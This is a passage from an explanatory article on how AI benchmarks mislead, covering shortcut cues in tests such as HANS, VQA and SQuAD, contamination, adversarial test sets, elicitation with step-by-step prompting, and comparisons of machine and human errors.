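People's errors followed a different pattern. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS, but they scored about the same where the answer was "entailment" (75%) as where it wasn't (77%), so they weren't following the shortcut rules. Three linguists averaged 97%.

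The team then built 30,000 new items from the same templates, about 8% of MNLI's size, and added them to the training data. BERT and most of the other systems then did very well on HANS, and BERT's MNLI score rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%. The training data had therefore caused much of the failure. But when the team left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types and scored 0% on others.

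### An argument test that BERT nearly passed

Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim, a reason, and two possible warrants, background facts that connect the reason to a conclusion. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong one is that they all do, which would support the opposite claim. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the test, concluded from early trials that a system could not solve it just by looking at words and phrases.

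Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, trained BERT on the task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 79.8%. The researchers distrusted the result because the items require knowledge about the world that the task doesn't supply, and there were only 1,210 training items.

The strongest cue they found was the word "not". On 64% of all items, "not" appears in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant is right 61% of the time. A system that always chose it, and guessed on the other items, would score

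$$0.64 \times 0.61 + 0.36 \times 0.50 \approx 57\%$$

On the test items alone, the same rule would give only about 52%, so "not" can't explain BERT's score by itself. There were evidently many other cues, because BERT's best run still got 71% when Niven and Kao showed it only the two warrants, with no claim or reason.

Because the wrong warrant always supports the opposite claim, the researchers could cancel the cues in the warrants. For each item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant the right one. A system that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times and gets one of the two items right. The researchers trained BERT on the original items and tested it on this balanced set. Its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%, which is chance.

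Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The experiment supports that conclusion for a BERT trained on these 1,210 items, but it does not show what the same network could have learned from data without the cues.

### Questions about pictures, without the pictures

The VQA benchmark had the same problem. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those that began "How many". Workers had looked at each photograph while writing questions about it, so they tended to ask about a clock tower only when there was one. A system could score 87% on questions that began "Do you see a" by answering "yes" without reading any further.

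Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, trained a network on the questions alone. It scored 48.21%, only 12 points below the winner of the 2016 contest, which also used the pictures and scored 60.36%.

VQA version 2.0 was designed to penalize systems that ignore the picture. Workers saw a question, its answer, and 24 photographs similar to the original. They picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "Is the man standing?" might then appear with one picture of a man standing and another of a man sitting. A system that ignores the picture gives the same answer to both and must get one wrong.

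On the balanced test, the contest winner fell to 54.22% and the question-only network to 41.40%. Retraining on the balanced data raised the winner to 59.14%, 16 points above a question-only network trained on the same data. Most of this recovery came from having about twice as many training items, since the winner reached 56.08% with a balanced training set of the original size.

### A distracting sentence

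Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, changed the test items themselves. They took passages from SQuAD and added one sentence at the end of each. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. They produced it in four steps:

1. They changed key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
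2. They chose a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as "Central Park".
3. A set of about 50 rules turned the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five online workers corrected the grammar independently, and three others threw out any version that was ungrammatical or contradicted the true answer.

This left up to five versions of each sentence. In the main experiment, the researchers tried them all on a system and kept the one that produced its worst answer. In a milder one, they picked a version at random. The table gives average F1 scores on 1,000 items:

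| | Original passage | Worst sentence added | Random sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 |

The 13-point drop for people exaggerates how much the sentences misled them. The main experiment counts the worst result from several groups of people answering the same question, and at least one group will probably make a mistake. With a sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the systems lost about 29.

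The systems also made different kinds of errors from people. In a close study of four of the systems, the wrong answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of failures, compared with 27.3% for people. The systems seem to have looked for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. That normally finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, because nobody has added a sentence meant to mislead.

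Jia and Liang then retrained one system on passages with added sentences, and its score on the main experiment rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the start and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to skip the last sentence and avoid the usual false answers.

### Balanced items and contrast sets

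Some benchmark designers have responded by balancing their tests so that a cue points to each answer equally often, as in VQA 2.0 and Niven and Kao's test. Contrast sets, which Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020, extend the idea to existing benchmarks. Experts make small changes to a test item, usually so that the right answer changes, and a system counts as consistent only if it gets every version right. This penalizes shortcuts, because if two versions of a yes-or-no question have opposite answers, a system that gives both the same answer gets half the questions right but none of the pairs.

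Designers can only balance the cues they know about. When Niven and Kao also trained models on balanced items, scores rose above chance again, and they traced the rise to cues in combinations of claim and warrant. Deleting suspicious items can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if designers remove every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in the other two classes and becomes a sign that the answer isn't "contradiction".

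Balancing also depends on finding suitable pairs. VQA's workers found no suitable second picture for 22% of the questions, and for about 9%, the second picture turned out to have the same answer as the first.

Winograd schemas were balanced from the start, but Ananya describes a remaining cue in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. In one schema, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" either removed or repaired. People write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees, so a language model can choose the roof from word statistics alone. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of the schemas that people couldn't be expected to solve. It got at least 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

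Having a language model write the items doesn't avoid the problem either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI's test items and 88% on items written by GPT-4. The GPT-4 items contained similar cues, apparently in a more regular form.

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes an audit before a benchmark's release. The designer hides the pictures and divides the test items into several parts. The designer then trains a model on all but one part, tests it on the remaining part, and repeats this for each part. If the model does well, the test contains cues that a system could learn without seeing the pictures. The usual control, running an existing model without the pictures, can miss cues that a model would find only after training on that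 test.

### Private test sets

A system can also get an answer right because the test item, or a close copy, was in its training data, a problem called contamination. This was a small risk when researchers trained networks on one labelled collection, but companies now train language models on text from across the web, where most benchmarks are freely available. Ananya notes that OpenAI acknowledged finding parts of BIG-bench and DROP in GPT-4's training data. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination because companies rarely publish their training data.

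Keeping the test items private prevents this, as long as they stay private. But when a company runs the model on its own servers, testers have to send the company the questions. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in the answer key.

Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent shortcuts if its questions come from the same source as the public training questions. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the private test questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test. The trained model had learned how the wording and structure of the questions hint at the answers, and the test questions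 followed the same patterns.

### Tests built from a model's failures

An adversarially collected test keeps only items that a chosen model got wrong. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), workers wrote hypotheses in three rounds, each time trying to fool a strong model. This reduced the cues in the hypotheses, but the scores are hard to interpret. In the second round, a RoBERTa network trained on the new data scored 43.3% when given both sentences and 42.6% when given only the hypothesis. With three labels, guessing gives about 33%. The paper treats these scores as a sign of the items' difficulty, but workers in that round had been trying to fool RoBERTa models, so the test was bound to be hard for RoBERTa in particular.

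Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that absolute scores on such tests are meaningless as measures of ability. Any imperfect model gets some possible items wrong, and it would score 0% on a test made up only of those items, however rare its errors are elsewhere.

Suppose model A answers 99,000 of 100,000 questions correctly and model B answers 50,000. A would score 0% on a test built from its 1,000 errors, and B would score 0% on a test built from its 50,000 errors, so these scores don't show how much better A is overall. A test built from A's errors can also rank B above A. If B's errors are unrelated to A's, B will correctly answer about half of the questions A missed and outscore A by about 50 percentage points.

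Even a careful human reader will sometimes disagree with the majority on a matter of judgement, and the scoring counts this as an error. That reader would score 0% on a test made only of those items. Jia and Liang's main experiment has a mild version of this problem, because keeping the worst of several results lowered the human score too.

Bowman objects partly to how researchers cite such results. He quotes papers that use low scores on Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation but don't mention how the test's makers chose the items. He also criticizes papers that apply Jia and Liang's result to current systems, although models from 2018 and 2019 did far better on the same passages.

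His argument doesn't apply to HANS in the same way, because McCoy and colleagues wrote the templates from a hypothesis about what networks learn rather than selecting items that BERT failed. A low score on the difficult half is therefore good evidence that BERT uses the three rules, although it is a poor estimate of how often BERT misreads ordinary sentences.

In his slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman accepts that adversarial collection is useful for finding weaknesses and promising for collecting training data. To measure ability, he recommends deciding which features of language matter, hiring careful workers to collect a representative sample, and checking every item. This is slow, but the tests can be small because pretrained models no longer need a large training set for every benchmark.

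### A test is narrower than its name

In May 2024, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell responded to a *Nature* headline about AI beating humans at basic tasks. In her newsletter post *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, she argued that surpassing people on a benchmark named after a general ability is different from surpassing them in that ability. A "reading comprehension" benchmark tests whatever its items require, which in SQuAD's case was finding a phrase in a passage known to contain the answer.

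Mitchell's reasons include contamination, shortcuts, and the possibility that test scores don't predict real-world performance for machines as they do for people. Someone who does well on a reading test can usually also summarise a letter or follow a recipe, so it is reasonable to infer a broad skill from a narrow test. That inference relies on experience with people, so somebody has to check separately whether the skills go together in a machine.

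### Do current models still use shortcuts?

Asadi and colleagues tested four models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, but withheld the images and videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. This ratio overstates the effect because raw scores include lucky guesses. On four-option questions, for example, a model that falls from 70% to 50% keeps 71% of its raw score, but only 56% of its score above the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, the models correctly answered many questions that were meant to require the images or videos.

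In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) returned to MNLI with eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They removed every noun from both sentences in each pair. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" would become "A is not taking for any of her", which is close to nonsense but still contains "not". They measured how much of each model's above-chance score remained.

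Seven of the eight models answered without working through the problem first. They kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance score on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had an incentive to avoid easy cues. Similarly, a RoBERTa network fine-tuned in the older way kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on Adversarial NLI.

Contamination does not seem to explain this difference, although MNLI is old and widely copied. The researchers searched the public training data for one family of models and found the premises of 72% of first-round Adversarial NLI items and 21% of MNLI items. The models were less robust on Adversarial NLI, even though more of its premises were in the training data. They were also no more robust on items whose premises were found than on other items.

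The best evidence comes from 368 items that none of the models could have seen, because the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its known cues, and volunteers checked the labels. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items than on the others. When they removed the function words that carry the cues, such as "not", the models kept less of their score on the MNLI-style items than on the others.

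These results show that current models can use the cues when little else is left, but they don't prove that the models rely on them when the whole sentence is there. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, was the exception to the main pattern. It kept almost the same share of its above-chance score on MNLI (43%) as on Adversarial NLI (38%). One model tested on 400 items per task is not enough to establish that reasoning before answering makes a model less dependent on shortcuts.

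## Does a wrong answer prove that the system lacks the ability?

A system can use a shortcut to get an item right without having the ability the item tests. A test-taker can also have the ability and still get the item wrong, like a student who knows the subject but panics in the exam. To account for both cases, linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on one occasion under given conditions.

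In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished between knowledge of a language and its use. People who say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still know the past tense of "swim". Most English speakers also know the grammar of "the cat that the dog that the boy fed chased ran away", but they struggle with it because they run out of working memory before the sentence ends.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should apply the distinction to machines too. He takes the study of infants as his model. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect a fall, but they may know that unsupported objects fall and just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists tested infants with a puppet show, which required only watching, the infants stared longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface.

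A fairer test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that could be because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who lived with a human family. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

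Firestone and Zhou applied this reasoning to image classifiers. Some networks label a meaningless pattern of stripes and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence. A person would describe the stripes, but a network trained on ImageNet can only output one of ImageNet's categories. When people also had to choose from a short list of such labels, they chose the network's label more often than chance would predict.

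*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its behaviour comes to that standard. These definitions avoid the word "knows", which may seem to treat a machine as a person.

A language model that has an ability can still fail a test of it because the task is unclear, the prompt reads like the start of a different kind of text, the model has no room for intermediate steps, or the input format hides information it needs. Testers try to remove these obstacles through elicitation, which means using prompts, examples, tools and thinking time to get a system's best answer.

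### The Trenton prompt

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus prompted GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", and the model continued with "Spanish". Marcus expected "English" because Trenton is in New Jersey, so he counted the answer as a failure.

The blogger Scott Alexander tried the same prompt on an improved version of GPT-3 for *My Bet*. The model also wrote "Spanish", then described the speaker as a proud Latina. Alexander thought this was sensible because Americans who grew up speaking English rarely tell each other that they speak it fluently, so someone from Trenton who mentions a language probably means a different one. He then changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", and GPT-3 wrote "English".

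"I speak fluent Spanish" is a plausible line in a stranger's life story but a poor answer to a question about what people in Trenton usually speak. The original prompt doesn't specify which the tester wants, and a model trained to continue text has no particular reason to treat it as a question. The second prompt, which is close to a direct question, shows that GPT-3 could link Trenton with English, but not that it would use that link reliably.

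People don't always give Marcus's answer either. *Humans vs Gary Marcus* reports a small test by Surge AI, which sells human evaluations to AI developers. The company published five completions each for Trenton, Hamburg and Mykonos, and about two thirds of the 15 named the obvious language. The Trenton answers included "English", "Trentonish" and a list that began with Spanish. Some of these people were clearly joking, so the test is weak evidence of how they reason, but it shows that the prompt leaves room for other answers. Some of GPT-3's answers to other prompts from Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis were wrong on any reading, so this defence doesn't cover all its errors.

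### No room for intermediate steps

A language model writes text piece by piece, with a limited amount of calculation for each piece. If it has to answer immediately, the whole calculation must fit within that limit. If it writes out intermediate results first, it can use them when producing later pieces, much as a person uses pen and paper for a long sum.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, tested this on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, then fed the question and the model's reasoning back to it with a phrase asking for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

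Neither the model nor the problems had changed, so the low scores had greatly understated what the model could do. To check that any extra sentence wouldn't have had the same effect, the team tried 16 of them on MultiArith, including these:

| Sentence added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7 |
| "Let's think" | 57.5 |
| "The answer is after the proof." | 45.7 |
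| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8 |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5 |

Only sentences that encouraged reasoning helped, and some helped much more than others. Examples that showed their steps worked better still. The model scored 93.0% with eight of them, compared with 33.8% with eight examples that gave only the answers. A tester could therefore have reported anything from 18% to 93% for the same model on the same test.

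The sentence helped smaller models little, which suggests that it brought out an ability the larger models already had. It also lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Sometimes a better prompt corrects a misleading score without revealing any ability. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored only 12.7% without intermediate steps, although guessing would give about 50%. The score rose to 54.3% when the team used a plainer phrase, "The answer is", to ask for the final answer, so the low score evidently came from how they had asked before. But 54.3% is still close to chance, and adding intermediate steps barely changed it.

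Developers have since trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to work through intermediate steps by default. Testers can limit how much such a model writes before answering, and Millière and Rathkopf cite an experiment in which scores on hard mathematics and science questions rose as the limit increased. They also describe an experimental model that repeats its internal calculation instead of writing out steps. In one test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because "the ____ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after few repetitions but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

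### Information that the input hides

Before most language models receive text, software cuts it into pieces, each a common word or part of a word, and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed list. "Strawberry" may reach the model as two or three numbers, which don't show which letters the pieces contain. To count the r's, the model must have learned from its training text how the pieces are spelled. This makes letter counting hard even for a model that can otherwise use the word well. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes this conversion of text into numbers, called tokenization, among the factors that can affect a model's performance.

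Hidden spelling does not always fully explain a wrong answer. In one of Kojima and colleagues' tests, the model had to join the last letters of four names. It got 0.2% right when it had to answer immediately and 57.6% when it worked step by step. The model received the names in the same format both times, so it could often recover the letters when it was able to work in steps.

It can be hard to tell whether such an obstacle is separate from the ability being tested. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then used a scrambled alphabet in the puzzles, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions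 in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool such as a programming language.

Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. If a model solved the scrambled puzzles when given a program to count for it, that would support Webb's explanation. If it still failed, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation would look stronger.

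### Did the people and the model take the same test?

Even with a well-designed test item, a comparison is unfair if people get more help than the machine. Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on nested sentences such as "The dogs that the boy that the teachers like feeds are hungry." The verb "are" has to agree with "dogs", nine words earlier, not with "boy". People did better than the models.

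Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the test sentences. As Millière and Rathkopf report, he gave the models prompts with a few examples to make up for this. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen. The original result was therefore poor evidence that the models couldn't handle nested grammar.

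Asking a model about grammar can also make a test harder. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied", either by asking which sentence was better or by checking which one the model gave a higher probability. Models often did better with the second method. A model may follow a grammatical rule in its predictions and still do badly on questions about the rule, as many people do.

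Millière and Rathkopf define anthropocentric bias as judging machines by human standards without good reason. One form, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that every failure shows a missing ability, ignoring obstacles like those above. Another, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a machine's success because its method differs from people's. They argue that a network can add if it has a general method for addition, even one that nobody uses, but not if it has only memorised a table of sums.

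Researchers can also expect too much of a model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for measuring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Researchers make this mistake when they excuse people's grammatical slips as lapses of attention but demand near-perfect scores from a model.

### GPT-3 and nonsense questions

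In July 2020 the programmer Kevin Lacker published *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He began his prompt with five factual questions and their answers, as OpenAI recommended, then asked his own questions. GPT-3 did well on trivia but also answered nonsense questions without expressing doubt. It wrote that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

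Lacker pointed out that his prompt contained no examples of nonsense questions. Every example had a straight answer, so the natural continuation was another straight answer. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI changed the prompt to say that the AI replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial with an extended version of his prompt, in which GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones.

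Those figures make it very unlikely that GPT-3 was guessing, but they don't show how it told the questions apart. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" The tester noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible "How" questions, and got a correct answer. He also turned some of the nonsense examples into eight sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of them, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" It seems to have relied partly on how closely a question resembled the examples.

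*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* repeated the exercise with a simpler prompt and also got both correct and mistaken rejections. Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He let it reply "I don't know" as well as "yo be real", and chose questions that were meaningful but odd. When he asked whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 rejected the question as nonsense. It replied "I don't know" when he asked if anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance on his small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

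Lacker's test did not show that GPT-3 was unable to recognise nonsense, because his prompt gave it no cue to reject a question. The later tests showed a real but patchy ability, with errors that few people would make.

### How much one failure proves

A failure counts as evidence against an ability only to the extent that an able system would have been less likely to fail. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. On a quick test, an able model would fail 40% of the time because of a poor prompt or some other obstacle, and an unable one would fail 95% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is

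$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.40}{0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

The failure lowers the chance from 50% to about 30%. If careful elicitation cuts an able model's failure rate to 5%, the same calculation gives

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.05$$

Repeating the quick test helps only if the failures have separate causes. After two independent failures, the chance that the system has the ability would fall to about 15%. If the same bad prompt caused both failures, the second adds almost no evidence.

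Successes need the same care. A prompt can help too much, for instance by hinting at the answer, and then an unable model passes more often. The last row below supposes that it passes 40% of the time:

| Test | Able model fails | Unable model fails | Chance of ability after a failure | Chance of ability after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 40% | 95% | 30% | 92% |
| Careful elicitation | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
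| Prompt that gives hints | 5% | 60% | 8% | 70% |

Like hints, shortcuts let a model that lacks the ability pass the test. The calculation also treats ability as all or nothing, but GPT-3's ability to spot nonsense was partial.

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* observes that a tester can prove GPT-3 is able to do something but can't prove that it isn't, since a slightly different prompt might work. That is true of strict proof, but some failures should still count as evidence that a system lacks an ability. Firestone gives the example of nine image networks that Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. The networks easily learned some other relations, such as whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance on this one. On one problem that people learned from six examples, the best network was still not significantly above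 chance after a million examples.

Firestone looked for an obstacle that might explain the networks' failure and found none. People and networks had the same two answers to choose from. The images were simple and didn't particularly suit people, since ducklings and pigeons can do similar tasks. He concluded that these networks lacked the ability, but accepted that another test might later show otherwise. His conclusion covers only the network designs that Kim's team tested.

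### Who has to find the right prompt?

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied to Alexander that unreliability is itself the problem, because people can't trust a system that works with one wording and fails with another, whatever ability it may have. He also said that even the successful prompts sometimes fail. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step". Its answer was nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born.

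Repeating a question word for word can also change the reply. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes and getting four contradictory answers. When a model's answers vary like this, a single run is weak evidence that it has or lacks an ability.

Marcus's objection is strong for ordinary users. Alexander could tell that his first Trenton prompt had gone wrong because he knew what answer Marcus wanted. Someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer can't check the reply this way, so they can't keep rewording the question until the reply is right. For them, the score with an ordinary prompt is the one that matters. But a researcher who wants to know what a model could do with skilled users needs the score with the best elicitation, because an ordinary prompt may badly understate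 the model's ability. Anyone who reports only one score should at least say how the tester obtained it.

### Finding out why a model failed

Some recent benchmarks sort failures by cause. The *Spatial Competence Benchmark* (2026) used a separate language model to give each low-scoring attempt one of five labels. Some attempts had a single slip in an otherwise correct answer. In many others, the tested model declined the task or returned an empty answer, which is little evidence about its spatial ability. Another common failure was an answer whose parts were right locally but didn't fit together. This persisted when the models had tools to do the calculations, so a shortage of computing steps doesn't seem to explain it. The reliability of these labels depends on the model that assigned them.

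*DistressBench* (2026) tests how models respond to people in a crisis. If a reply lacks something the scoring rules call for, such as practical sources of help, the model may have been unable to provide it or may have left it out. The researchers gave each model its own account of what was missing and had it try again. The new reply met the requirement 53.2% of the time, so about half of these omissions were not due to inability. The cause of the rest is unknown, because another prompt might have worked. In some cases the model wrote that the omission was the right choice, so the failure was partly a disagreement with the scoring rules.

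Researchers can sometimes look inside the model. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each logic problem in several forms that have the same answer. The researchers could read the answers to short problems from the internal activity of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, even when its output leaned towards a default answer. This may be a case of competence without performance, but Millière and Rathkopf caution that information can be readable inside a network even if the network makes little use of it.

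Consistent answers can also mislead. When the same researchers switched off selected parts of another model, Qwen3-8B, the share of problems it answered the same way across presentations rose from 81% to 93%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell from 64.5% to 59%.

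## How did machine errors differ from human errors?

Two test-takers can get the same score but miss different items, so researchers have to look at the wrong answers to compare a machine's errors with a person's. They collect all the errors, or a sample if there are too many to read, and set aside those caused by mistakes in the answer key. They sort the rest by likely cause, then check whether people miss the same items.

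### Reviewing every mistake

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a Google network that had a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on ImageNet. They scored it on images for which Shankar and colleagues had listed the valid labels. When any of those labels counted as correct, it got 96.3%, with 676 answers marked wrong.

Five of the researchers reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes. They didn't use online workers, because the remaining mistakes are often too hard for non-experts to judge. Nobody had checked 221 of the answers, because no earlier network had given them. Each reviewer judged these 221 alone, and then the group discussed and voted on every image they disagreed about. Sometimes only one reviewer had noticed the decisive evidence. In one case, the network had answered "taxi cab" for a picture of a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified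 the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found the same model with the same style of number plate, so they marked the answer correct.

In 140 of the 221 cases, the network was right or the key was wrong. After a second look at the other answers, the reviewers had set aside 298 of the original 676 as correct, unclear or the fault of the key. This left 378 mistakes and raised the network's accuracy to 97.9%. They sorted the 378 into four kinds:

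| Kind of mistake | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar categories | A wall clock called a sundial | 64.0 |
| Naming a listed category that resembles an unlisted object | A chinchilla called a hamster | 14.3 |
| Naming something that isn't there, often because the surroundings suggest it | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and a mouse but no computer | 13.8 |
| Misreading an unusual example of a category | A stove called a hamper | 7.9 |

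The reviewers also rated how serious each mistake was. A mistake was "major" if a person who understood the categories would find it obviously wrong, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, another large white dog, was "minor". The network made 155 major mistakes, about 41% of the 378 mistakes the reviewers confirmed but only 23% of the 676 in the original marking.

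An earlier error analysis had a similar result. The forum post *AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that the makers of a 2016 contest entry sorted its errors into categories. The post attributes only 43% of the errors to the system, and the rest to the answer key or the scoring rules.

The reviewers looked only at answers marked wrong, so the review could raise the network's score but not lower it. If the network gave the same wrong answer as the key, it kept the point. The ratings also depend on the judgement of five people who, as they point out, aren't experts on dogs.

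With the corrected key, the network scored 97.8% on the 1,000 images that Shankar's five labellers had also labelled, and a second network, Greedy Soups, scored 98.6%. Person E, the best of the five, scored 97.4%. On objects alone, person E was still ahead with 99.0%, compared with 98.1% for the first network and 98.8% for Greedy Soups, though the lead over Greedy Soups was only about one image. The first network could therefore outscore a highly trained person overall and still make errors such as labelling dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

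Vasudevan and colleagues turned 68 of the major mistakes into a small test, ImageNet-M. They kept only images on which at least three of four chosen networks had made a major mistake. The Google network scored 0 out of 68 because the researchers picked the images from its errors, whereas most older and weaker networks got between 10 and 25 right. Bowman described this problem with adversarially collected tests. One strong network that was not used in the selection got 42 right, so the technology of 2022 could classify most of the images correctly.

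### Do people and machines miss the same items?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows how far two test-takers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The observed agreement is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. If their errors were unrelated, test-takers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would agree on this share of items:

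$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency, written as the Greek letter kappa, is the agreement beyond that level, divided by the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two test-takers each get 90 of 100 items right. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the observed agreement is 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In this example, each has ten errors and they share five of them. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of shared errors:

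| Errors in common, out of 10 each | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

A faulty answer key can make two test-takers look more alike than they are. Karpathy and the other ImageNet labeller made 11 and 24 errors on the 204 images they both labelled, with five in common, which gives a kappa of about 0.23. But the key was wrong for two of those five images, and if both people get credit for them, kappa falls to 0.14.

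Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet and with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system. One set of 1,280 pictures combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The table gives average kappas for those pictures. AlexNet is the network from Toronto that won the 2012 contest, and ResNet-50 is a version of the design that won in 2015.

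| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

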